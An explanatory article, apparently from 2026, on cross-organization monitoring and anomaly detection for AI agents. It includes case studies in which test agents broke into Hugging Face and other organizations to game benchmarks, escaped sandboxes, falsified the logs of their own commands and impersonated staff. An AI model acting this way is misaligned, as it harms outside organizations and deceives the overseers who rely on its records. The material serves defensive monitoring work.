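# Detecting anomalous AI agent activity across organizations

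## What is cross-organization monitoring of AI agents, and who sees what?

Cross-organization monitoring of AI agents is the search for harmful or unusual agent activity in records that several organizations hold. An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly plans a step, uses a tool and observes the result until the task ends. The tool may be a web browser, a company's ordering system or a channel to another firm's agent, so one task can involve half a dozen largely unrelated organizations. Each keeps its own telemetry, the logs, alerts and other records that its systems produce about their activity. Most of the monitoring methods come from intrusion detection, which computer scientists have developed since the 1980s to spot break-ins. Intrusion detection was designed for computers and networks under one owner's control, but an agent's task often runs across systems that no single owner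 controls.

### One purchase, five sets of records

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to buy replacement bearings. The agent's software runs on servers that the manufacturer rents from a cloud host. At every step, the software sends text to a model provider, the organization that runs the language model, and receives the model's output. The agent searches an online marketplace, exchanges messages with a seller's agent, agrees on a price and places the order. The manufacturer is the deployer because it set the agent to work and is responsible for it. The marketplace and the seller are receiving organizations because another organization's agent contacts their services.

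Purchases in which AI agents act for both the buyer and the seller are still mostly in the future. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), an analysis from Australia's Gradient Institute, cites Pactum, whose agents already negotiate with suppliers for Walmart. For now, humans negotiate on the suppliers' side.

Contracts and settings change the details, but the records of such a purchase would usually divide like this:

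| | Prompts | Reasoning text | Tool calls | Network addresses | Payments | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model provider** | Yes, tied to an account | Yes | The model's request and any result sent back to it, but not the action itself | Only the machine that calls the model | Only if mentioned in the text | Only if a later prompt mentions them |
| **Deployer (buyer)** | Yes | All, a summary or none, depending on the provider | Yes | Its own servers and the services they contact | What it paid | Whether the right parts arrived |
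| **Marketplace** | No, only messages sent through it | No | Only requests that reach its own service | Where each side's requests come from | Yes, if it handles payment | Orders, disputes and refunds |
| **Seller** | Its own agent's only | Its own agent's, if the provider returns it | Its own agent's only | Often just the marketplace's | What it received | Shipments and returns |
| **Cloud host** | Not normally | Not normally | Not normally, only running machines and traffic | Yes, with times and volumes | No | No |

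The seller's agent also has a model provider and a cloud host, so the full record of one order for bearings may be spread across seven places.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes an observability gap between the provider and the services an agent touches. The paper assumes that the provider logs each model call with its input, output, time, session and account. These logs cover only what crosses the provider's own interface, so they omit the agent's actions in the outside world and any rewriting the deployer's software does before text reaches the model. A service that the agent harms can see the actions, the accounts they came from and the network traffic, but none of these identifies the provider or the customer account behind the agent. According to the paper, attribution of the 2026 intrusion into the model-hosting company Hugging Face emerged only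 when Hugging Face's investigation connected with OpenAI's.

The deployer has the fullest view of its own agent, but leaving the monitoring to that deployer fails if it is careless or malicious. Even a diligent manufacturer cannot know how the seller's agent treats its other customers.

### How anomaly detection works

*Anomaly detection*, a standard survey (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009), defines the problem as finding patterns in data that do not conform to expected behaviour. A detector needs a description of normal behaviour (the baseline), a score for how far new behaviour departs from it, and a threshold above which the detector raises an alert.

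A made-up case shows the arithmetic. Over three months the purchasing agent places 20 orders a day on average, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 4. A simple score is the distance from the average in standard deviations:

score = |orders today − 20| ÷ 4

A day with 26 orders scores 1.5, and a day with 35 scores 3.75. If the threshold is 3, the detector flags only the second day. The score doesn't measure harm. The factory may have needed more parts because a production line broke down. An anomaly is just activity that differs from the baseline by more than the set threshold, so somebody still has to find out why it happened.

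Detectors can score much more detailed data than a daily count. *TraceAegis* (2025) proposes a detector that starts from an agent's execution history, which lists each action followed by its result. It also allows for non-malicious deviations, such as a tool returning a result that makes no logical sense.

Two rates measure how good a detector is. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Because harmful cases are rare, even a low false-positive rate can give reviewers far more false alerts than real ones. Suppose the agents on a marketplace carry out 10,000 tasks a day, of which 10 are harmful, and the detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 9 harmful tasks and about 100 harmless ones, so roughly one alert in twelve is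 for a harmful task.

A different technique is to match activity against known indicators, which are specific items that point to known harmful activity, such as a network address, an account name or a file hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents). The marketplace might keep a list of accounts that took payment and never shipped, and block any order that involves one of them. This requires no model of normal behaviour and produces few false alarms if the list is accurate, but it misses a fraudulent seller whom nobody has reported yet. Anomaly detection can catch that seller, though it can also flag an honest seller who is new.

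Researchers usually sort anomalies by how much surrounding data it takes to recognize them. A point anomaly can be recognized on its own, such as when an agent orders 40,000 bearings for a factory that has never bought more than 500.

A contextual anomaly looks normal until one knows the circumstances. *A layered architecture for log analysis in complex IT systems* (2025) gives the example of a system log in which a computer sends mail, a routine event, before its mail service has started. Reid and colleagues describe a similar case in purchasing. A buyer authorizes its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, then lowers the limit partway through several days of negotiation after realizing it meant $10,000. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A $15,000 order would have been within the limit on the first day but not on the last.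 Neither the marketplace nor the seller can see the change, which is recorded in the buyer's permission system.

*Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) notes that in a collective anomaly, each moment in a sequence often appears normal, but together they form an anomalous pattern. For example, the manufacturer might require a person to approve any order above $1,000, and the agent might place twelve $900 orders with twelve different sellers within one hour. Each seller has only one unremarkable order, so no threshold on the seller's side would reveal the pattern. *A Formal Approach to Anomaly Detection* adds a combined type, a group of events that is anomalous only in a particular context. The twelve orders, for instance, might be harmless during the week of an annual restocking.

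### Why agents are hard to baseline

A baseline requires history, and most agents have very little. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) gives the lifecycle of a configured agent as a session or a task, and by default an agent keeps no memory between interactions. A bank can compare a cardholder's activity with her previous five years, but an agent that runs for five minutes has no comparable record. The natural alternative is to baseline the configuration (the same instructions, tools and job) and count every run as one more sample. This should work for a deployer that keeps records across runs, but *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that current frameworks for deploying agents do not maintain baselines across sessions. Building a baseline is even harder for a marketplace, which usually cannot tell which visits came from the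 same configuration.

Agents also act under identities that are not their own. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organizations treated agents as separate identities. The rest ran them on shared API keys (secret strings that software presents to gain access; 45.6%) or on credentials inherited from a human user. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that if an agent uses a person's credential, no one can later tell from the logs which of them acted. If a purchasing clerk lends the agent her login, for example, the marketplace's baseline for her account combines her office-hours orders with the agent's, which may come at any hour. The marketplace then gets either many more alerts or a baseline too loose to catch anything.

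Better credentials exist, but adoption is patchy. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Of these, 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets users grant software limited access without sharing a password. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) argues that monitors also cannot rely on behaviour alone to tell agents from ordinary software on a developer's workstation. Workstations are probably a harder case than most, because ordinary programming tools also run scripts and open connections all day.

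Agents' work is also varied. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an agent chooses its actions while running, from inputs its developer never saw, and can pass work on to other agents. Its behaviour can vary even when the task stays the same. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) uses the term "baseline behavioural drift" for the variation that appears when someone runs identical prompts repeatedly, which comes from random sampling in the model and from the systems that serve it. A detector has to treat all of that variation as normal, which leaves more room for harmful behaviour inside the normal range. Even for human employees, systems that model each person's usual behaviour still produce far more false positives than analysts can review, according to *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), partly because judging an odd event requires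 knowledge of the person's role, current task and wider organization.

Finally, the model itself can change without any action by the deployer. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers update a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), safety policies and serving systems without changing the address that customers call. The agent may then behave differently. *Recursive Governance* (2026) warns that a monitor still using the old model's baseline can raise spurious alarms or give a false sense of coverage. It recommends that the deployer suspend the agent, discard the baseline, build a new one and reinstate the agent only after it passes validation. This means downtime at every model release, and it works only if the deployer learns of the change. The seller and the marketplace normally would not hear of the change and would see only a customer that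 had started acting strangely.

These difficulties are greatest for general-purpose agents. In consultations with industry, Reid and colleagues found that companies mostly keep their customer-facing agents narrow, with set procedures and strict guardrails. An agent that can only look up an order and issue a refund can behave unusually in only a few ways, so a fairly crude baseline may be enough for it.

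### Trust boundaries and the three settings

A trust boundary is the line past which an organization cannot inspect or control systems and must rely on another party's word or on proof. The manufacturer in the example has a separate trust boundary with its model provider, its cloud host and the marketplace. Reid and colleagues use the term "cross-organisational opacity" for what happens at the boundary between organizations, where the deployer cannot examine the other side's agent and the two sides' logs, identity systems and monitoring do not work together by default.

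How much organizations can monitor across their boundaries depends on the rules they share. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents. An organization chooses its setting by deciding where to deploy its agents, regardless of their technical capabilities.

Under singular governance, one organization governs every agent. An example would be the manufacturer's maintenance agent asking its purchasing agent for bearings, with the task going no further. The manufacturer can give each running agent its own identifier, record every action and handoff, and assemble a trace, which is the ordered record of a task's steps, linked by a common identifier. It can check each handoff for anomalies and stop an agent at once. Human attention is scarce, however, because agents act faster than reviewers can read. Reid and colleagues suggest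 capping each reviewer's load and planting known errors in the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. Even here, one trust boundary usually remains, because Reid and colleagues count an outside model vendor as a joint deployer of the agent, and the manufacturer cannot inspect the vendor's systems.

In federated governance, several organizations deploy agents under agreed rules, as on the marketplace. Each participant can still inspect only its own agents, but a central operator can observe them all. The operator can look for patterns across the population, such as supposedly independent sellers raising their prices in step, and can suspend the agents involved. The rules can also require participants to report incidents and share monitoring data from their agents, so the extent of monitoring depends on what participants agree to. Without a data-sharing requirement, the marketplace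 operator can see price changes but not the reasoning text that might explain them.

Open environments have no common authority. The purchasing agent enters one when it follows a link from the marketplace to an unknown seller's own website. The manufacturer can still monitor its own agent, compare the agent's behavior with an internal baseline and log whatever comes back from outside, but no operator monitors both sides. Methods for detecting patterns across many voluntary participants, or from a partial view, are at an early stage. Some payment systems provide a little of the missing information. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank each recognize that an agent made a purchase, but only when the agent pays through that system.

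In some settings, an observer may not know how many parties are present. Reid and colleagues cite an investigation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in which security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million registered agents. Counting each account as a separate party would have overstated the number of parties by a factor of nearly 90.

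## What happened when agents crossed into other organizations in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion but could not tell whose agents were responsible. OpenAI had the agents' prompts, reasoning text and tool calls, but did not know the agents had attacked another company. The two companies connected their evidence on July 20, a week after the attack ended.

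In principle, this case was easier than the purchase of bearings. OpenAI was both the model provider and the deployer, so it did not have to ask another company for the agents' reasoning or an account holder's name.

### What Hugging Face could see

An anomaly-detection pipeline caught the compromise, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16. The pipeline uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in security telemetry, and correlating those signals revealed the compromise. Hugging Face dates the detection only to "earlier this week", and the activity ended on Monday, July 13. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

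Hugging Face could work out from its own systems which machines the attacker had reached and which credentials it had taken. It also concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (isolated environments for running code). It could not identify which model the system used, but thought it might be a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

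The logs also could not show why the agents were there. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint after OpenAI came forward on July 21. By then Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

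The investigators first sent more than 17,000 recorded events to commercial models, which Tom's Hardware identifies as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model. The models refused because the logs contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own servers. It estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days, and neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in the logs left the company. Keeping the credentials private would matter to any victim considering sharing its logs, because stolen credentials can let someone else in if the company has not yet cancelled all of them.

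Even so, Hugging Face's own logs did not cover the whole intrusion. Its July 27 timeline reconstructs about 17,600 actions, and SC Media's *Dead drops in public* explains that the company combined its own logs with agent logs recovered from an outside machine that the agents had used as a launchpad. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily counts as 3,779 actions on July 9, 1,135 on July 10, 7,677 on July 11, 3,892 on July 12 and 1,130 on July 13. The first two days make up 28% of the total, and the agents did not extract anything from Hugging Face's servers until early on July 11. Hugging Face therefore probably relied on the outside machine's logs for much of the opening phase.

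Those outside records also misled people about who owned the launchpad. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face issued a correction on July 30. An unknown third party had set up the machine and labelled it CyberGym, the name of an existing security benchmark, so the name in a log was not evidence that the benchmark's maintainers were involved.

### What OpenAI could see, and missed

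The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the company had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capability. It had put the agents in sandboxes that were supposed to have no direct internet access, though the agents could fetch software from an internal package server. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

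OpenAI let three outside researchers examine more than a thousand transcripts, the step-by-step logs of what each agent wrote and did. Two of the researchers came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack, and in their reasoning text they acknowledged that it was out of scope and unethical. OpenAI therefore had explicit evidence of the attack while it was happening, but it had focused its monitoring of reasoning text on internal coding work rather than on research tests like this one.

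The reasoning text also reveals the motive better than server logs could. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's view that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat the evaluation, since the agent had inferred that Hugging Face might host the benchmark's reference solutions. Wijk and colleagues agree about the cheating but found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

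Transcripts can also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified the record of their own commands in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements are hard to reconcile without knowing which logs each refers to. Another company's records can help check a transcript, though Hugging Face also had to separate decoy activity from real damage in its own records.

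People at OpenAI had noticed parts of the problem for weeks. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it was not allowed to. On June 27, a security tool flagged a port sweep, a scan for network services that accept connections. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

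Late on July 4, heavy agent activity knocked out the package server. An alert the next day led responders to signs that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the vulnerable paths. The cyber tests resumed on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet understand the significance of the message board. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents were on the internet again.

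In June and July the tools raised alerts, and the people who investigated them seem to have treated the activity as a problem inside OpenAI's own research environment. OpenAI told JFrog, the maker of the package server, about the vulnerability on July 6. OpenAI's report doesn't describe a similar notice to Hugging Face, although agents had already used Hugging Face users' access tokens (which work like API keys) in May.

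Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found more of the May activity only in September. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, he traced probing of Hugging Face back to May 13 and called it a missed chance to prevent the July attack. He and other researchers found no evidence that the May probing had led to a breach.

Put side by side, the two companies' evidence looks like this:

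| Date | Inside OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| May 13 | An agent uses an exposed token to look for a missing file | Two users' accounts send unusually formatted files |
| May 26 | A team notices the message board and forbidden internet access | Users' accounts create repositories and save files |
| June 27 | An alert leads responders to the message board, and the test continues | Nothing reported |
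| July 5 | Responders find that someone has taken over the package server | Nothing reported |
| July 10 | Agents post 14 working Hugging Face tokens on the message board | The tokens belong to ordinary users |
| July 11–13 | Hundreds of agents discuss and carry out the attack | Intruders reach internal systems and take credentials |
| July 16 | No investigation of an outside attack | The company announces an intrusion by unknown agents |
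| July 19 | An alert reports unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Its own investigation continues |
| July 20 | Responders find Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files | The company has already replaced two of them |

OpenAI claims that the monitoring of reasoning text it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The company made this estimate after it knew what to look for. Its responders had also seen the message board on June 27 and let the test run, so an earlier page might not have led them to stop it. OpenAI now expects the teams it pages to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

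### How the two companies made the link

According to its report, OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. It did not know then that it might be the source of the intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the contact to July 16 in a chronology he compiled from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

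At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual identity-related calls from accounts tied to the package server. The agents responsible were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, activity that OpenAI says played no part in the events leading to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face by investigating this internal one, six days after the Hugging Face attack had ended. If the agents had not also attacked OpenAI's systems, the company might have learned of its role in the breach much later, or from someone else.

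While cleaning up, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account at another company, which OpenAI's report calls Organization 1. On July 20 they contacted Hugging Face so it could cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. It added that its investigation had found the hostname of OpenAI's package server and the same account at Organization 1.

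The matching credentials suggested, but did not prove, that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI says only that they raised the possibility. Some of the tokens the agents used had been exposed on the internet, where several attackers could have found them, and the password to the Organization 1 account had also leaked publicly. The hostname was stronger evidence because it pointed to one company, though by itself it could have meant that an outsider had broken into OpenAI and was attacking from there. With all three, coincidence was no longer a serious explanation. They matched because the agents had left the same traces in both places, although none was an identifier designed to link records across companies.

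The link came nine days after the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers, and only because of a phone call or message about something else.

### Which shared record would have revealed it sooner?

The earliest candidate dates from 20:04 UTC on May 26, when a system through which OpenAI's agents reached the web logged their first write to a Hugging Face repository, under a real user's account. Both companies could therefore have had a record of the same event more than six weeks before the breach. Hugging Face's record would have looked like a user saving a file. Only OpenAI could have known that an agent was using someone else's token, and only by checking. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this activity to the July incident, so catching it might have prompted tighter controls without exposing the later plan.

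A better candidate is the batch of 14 tokens that an agent posted on the message board at 09:41 UTC on July 10. All were valid and gave write access to Hugging Face. The first extraction of data from a Hugging Face server came 19 hours later, and the agents first ran a command on one 30 hours after the post. If OpenAI had automatically searched its research servers for strings that look like other companies' credentials and sent each match to the company that issued it, Hugging Face could have cancelled the tokens before the breach. This would not have required OpenAI to judge the agents' intentions or share any reasoning text. Cancelling the tokens might only have delayed the attack, because agents had been finding exposed Hugging Face tokens since May.

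The hostname would have been the most useful record for tracing the attack afterward. Hugging Face extracted indicators from its logs, but its July 16 disclosure listed none of them. OpenAI's staff had learned of the incident by the next day. If the disclosure had included the hostname and the Organization 1 account, they could have searched their own records for both, and the link might have been found on July 17 instead of July 20. OpenAI's report does not give the date when Hugging Face found the hostname, so this may not have been possible that early. Caution is also reasonable because publishing a named company's hostname amounts to accusing that company, which in many intrusions is another victim. A private question to OpenAI would have carried less risk.

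Sharing network addresses, which are probably what defenders exchange most often, would have helped little here. The agents reached Hugging Face partly through the launchpad and other public services, so many of the addresses in Hugging Face's logs belonged to bystanders.

Some of the evidence was public during the attack. The security vendor behind the SC Media article had automatically catalogued two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents were storing material, and had retrieved 510 of the 544 objects in them, including tools and stolen files. But the upload times cover less than nine hours of the roughly 108-hour campaign, and the vendor published its analysis after both companies had explained the attack.

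### How three other cases compare

The delay was much shorter in one of the other cases that came to light in 2026, and much longer in another.

| Case | First to notice | How the receiving organization learned who was responsible | Time since the first access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | It compared evidence with OpenAI | 9 days |
| Australian Medicare portal | Apparently OpenAI, on an unstated date | OpenAI told the government | 84 days |
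| Epoch AI | Epoch AI, the same day | The company testing the agents told it | 1 day |
| Three organizations that Anthropic's models breached | Anthropic and its outside evaluator, by late July | Investigators contacted it | About three months for the earliest |

On June 18, an OpenAI model that was being trained to do medical research online accessed non-public files in an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. According to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*, the portal holds no individual medical information, and the government says that Medicare's underlying systems were not compromised. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency concerned, on September 10. Automated downloads are probably common on a portal like this, so the model's activity might not have stood out.

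Mint does not report when OpenAI discovered the access. That date matters because an 84-day delay in finding the access calls for better monitoring, while a delay in reporting it calls for a firmer duty to notify. By August, OpenAI had reviewed more than 7 billion agent trajectories while investigating the Hugging Face incident, according to Arent's notes on a talk by two of its researchers. Either that review did not cover the Medicare run, or it covered the run without flagging it, or OpenAI knew and took a month or more to tell the government. Outside researchers have since found other traces. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports an attempt on a different Australian government website in the same week.

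The research organization Epoch AI publishes the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. In October 2026 the safety company Trajectory Labs asked agents for the official answers to FrontierMath problems that did not exist, and told them never to give up. On October 20 about 40 of the agents began probing Epoch's website. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* describes how Epoch noticed and set up a hotline through which the agents could write to its staff. In three hours Epoch received 487 messages, some from agents posing as its employees, and 36,411 requests to a decoy service. Trajectory Labs discovered the activity by reading the agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning.

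Both sides noticed the activity independently within a day, which happened in none of the other cases. The traffic was heavy enough to be hard to miss, and the evaluator was reading its transcripts promptly. Even then, Epoch could not verify which model the agents ran on and had to rely on Trajectory Labs' statement that it was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The agents' own messages were little help because some gave false identities.

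Tom's Hardware France's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs has acknowledged failing to ask Epoch's permission before the tests. Asking could have spared Epoch the first day's uncertainty. After Epoch learned the source of the activity, the two organizations moved the tests to a local copy of the website, but agents reached the real one again on October 23. Epoch agreed to take part in further tests from October 26, and Trajectory Labs suspended all of them on November 2, according to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* states that no one accessed private data.

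The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similarly short delay in detection. It ran one cyber evaluation 122 times between July 25 and July 28, and in 10 of the runs an agent acted against real targets on the internet. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on July 28 and contained the incident within about an hour. Outside AISI, a human reviewer at an open-source project had caught and rejected malicious code that one of the agents submitted. AISI had an advantage over OpenAI because it was watching the traffic leaving its own network, but it too took up to three days to notice the activity.

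In July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organizations during tests of their cyber capabilities. The tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Business Today's *Now, Google Gemini becomes latest AI model to break out* attributes the access to a "misunderstanding" that left Claude connected to the internet.

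Irregular, an outside evaluator, was testing models for Anthropic, Meta and Google. Google's models accessed three companies' systems in May, and Google says it learned of this from Irregular in late July. Irregular attributes the incidents at the different developers to the same issue, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. Each developer could examine its own models' behaviour, but Irregular was much better placed to see that their incidents had a common cause.

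Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that in one of the evaluations, Irregular's engineers invented a name for the target company that turned out to match a real domain. A transcript of such a run can look ordinary, because the agent is attacking the company it was told to attack. The domain's owner knows that the company is real but may not know about the test. Reviewers could still catch the mistake by comparing the addresses in the transcript with the internal addresses in the agent's instructions, though they might find nothing if they searched for signs that the agent knew it was doing wrong.

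Anthropic scanned 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents but missed a fourth, which it disclosed in September. If each incident filled one transcript, about one transcript in 35,000 would contain an incident. A scan with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would then flag about 141 harmless transcripts along with the real incidents. Anthropic's scan detected at most 75% of incidents, since any still undiscovered would lower that rate.

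## Why can one organization's monitoring miss what several could detect together?

OpenAI's transcripts contained explicit evidence of the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI could have caught it alone by reading them in time. Detection is harder when each organization has only weak evidence, or none at all. Organizations may then need joint detection, which computes a result from the data of several organizations, whether or not they see one another's records.

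### Nine weak signals

Suppose a fault makes a manufacturer's purchasing agent cancel too many orders, and the agent buys from nine sellers. Each seller counts how many orders each customer cancels in a quarter. For harmless customers of this size, the counts follow a bell curve with an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. The faulty agent averages 24 cancellations with every seller. Each seller scores its customers in standard deviations above the normal average, so the faulty agent's scores average 1. A score of 1 wouldn't stand out to any seller, because about one in six harmless customers scores at least that high.

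The sellers will accept a total false-positive rate of 0.1%, or one harmless customer flagged in every 1,000. Their chance of catching the faulty agent depends on how they combine their data. In the formulas, Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x.

| Method | Formula | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| One seller alone | 1 − Φ(3.09 − 1) | 1.8% |
| Nine separate alarms | 1 − [Φ(3.69 − 1)]⁹ | 3% |
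| Sum of nine scores, independent noise | 1 − Φ(3.09 − 9/3) | 46% |
| Sum of nine scores, noise correlated at 0.2 | 1 − Φ(3.09 − 9/4.84) | 11% |

A seller working alone has to set its threshold at 3.09 standard deviations to flag only one harmless customer in 1,000. That threshold is about 32 cancellations, which the faulty agent rarely reaches.

If all nine sellers raise alarms separately, each one adds a chance to catch the agent and a chance to flag a harmless customer. To keep the combined false-positive rate at 0.1%, each seller must cut its own rate to about 0.011%, which raises its threshold to 3.69. The higher threshold cancels most of the benefit of having nine chances to catch the agent.

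Adding up the scores works far better. The faulty agent's total averages 9, while the random variations partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of the total is only √9 = 3. The fault therefore shifts the total by three standard deviations. The group would expect 180 canceled orders from a harmless customer and 216 from the faulty agent, and it would raise an alert at about 217.

This assumes that the sellers' noise is independent, which it often isn't. A slump in demand for machinery could lead a perfectly healthy agent to cancel orders with every seller at once. When each pair of sellers' scores has the same correlation, the formula for the spread becomes:

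standard deviation of the total = √(9 + 9 × 8 × correlation)

At a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation rises from 3 to 4.84, and the detection rate falls to 11%. Recruiting more sellers would raise the rate, but at the same correlation even an unlimited number would detect the agent only about 20% of the time. A group that overlooked the correlation and kept its old threshold would flag 2.8% of harmless customers, 28 times as many as it intended. The sellers could remove some of the shared noise by comparing each customer with others in the same quarter, though that would not help if the slump affected only this manufacturer.

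Pooling also works only if the sellers know that all nine scores concern the same agent, which normally requires a shared identifier. Suppose they match three scores correctly and the other six belong to ordinary customers. The total then averages 3, a shift of one standard deviation, and the detection rate drops to 1.8%, the same as for one seller alone.

Summing across sellers can hide a strong signal from one of them. If the agent cancels 36 orders on average with one seller and behaves normally with the other eight, separate alarms catch it about 62% of the time, while a test on the pooled sum catches it about 4% of the time. A group that expects both concentrated and spread-out activity would have to run both tests and split its false-positive allowance between them.

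### Rare harm and shared alerts

A better detector still has to cope with the rarity of harm. Suppose the members of a monitoring group handle 10 million agent sessions a day, of which 100 are harmful, and their detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It catches 90 harmful sessions and flags about 10,000 harmless ones:

share of alarms that are real = 90 ÷ (90 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

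*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this reasoning to computer break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy without considering how rare its target is. Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If a detector flagged every intrusion record and one in 100,000 harmless records, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it flagged one in 1,000 harmless records instead, only about 2% would be real.

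Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate limits such a system far more than the detection rate does, and the same is true of the monitoring group. Catching all 100 harmful sessions would raise the share of real alarms from 0.9% to only 1%. To make half of the alarms real, the group would have to cut its false-positive rate to about one in 110,000.

Axelsson also believed that a security officer would quickly learn to ignore all alarms if only a small share were real, even when there were few enough to investigate. If members forward every alarm, each recipient gets some 10,000 false ones a day, and checking them at five minutes each would take more than 100 full-time reviewers. Members who don't check might block the accounts named, so one seller's mistake could shut an honest manufacturer out of nine businesses.

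Members could instead share an alert only when two organizations flag the same session. If their errors are independent, they would both flag about 81 harmful sessions and only 10 harmless ones. But similar detectors tend to make similar mistakes. If the second organization's detector also flags one in twenty of the harmless sessions that the first one flags, false alerts rise to 500, and only 14% of the shared alerts are real. This approach also requires that both organizations can see the session and can tell that it is the same one.

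A false-positive rate of 0.1% is optimistic by the standard of current research. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) tested detectors for backdoored agents, which misbehave when a particular trigger appears. The best version wrongly flagged 7.1% of harmless sessions. Sanna calculates that a company with 10,000 sessions a day, 1% of them backdoored, would get about 703 false flags, so roughly one flag in nine would be real. The same rate would produce around 700,000 false alarms a day for the monitoring group.

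*OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for a different target. The researchers labelled 31,264 runs of the open-source agent OpenClaw for anomalies such as ignoring an error or writing to an outside system too early. These are signs of unreliable work, not necessarily of attacks. Language models without special training flagged 42–50% of the runs as anomalous, but only 14.8% were. A smaller model that the researchers trained for the task flagged 18.2% and caught 81% of the anomalous runs, which implies a false-positive rate of about 7%.

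Both detectors could probably reach a lower rate with a stricter threshold, but they would miss more attacks, and published evaluations rarely show how many more. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) audited eleven detectors that work on agent traces and found that none of their evaluations varied the share of attacks in the test data. Half of Sanna's test traces were backdoored. A detector that does well on that mix may be useless where only one session in 100,000 is harmful.

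### Patterns that no participant sees whole

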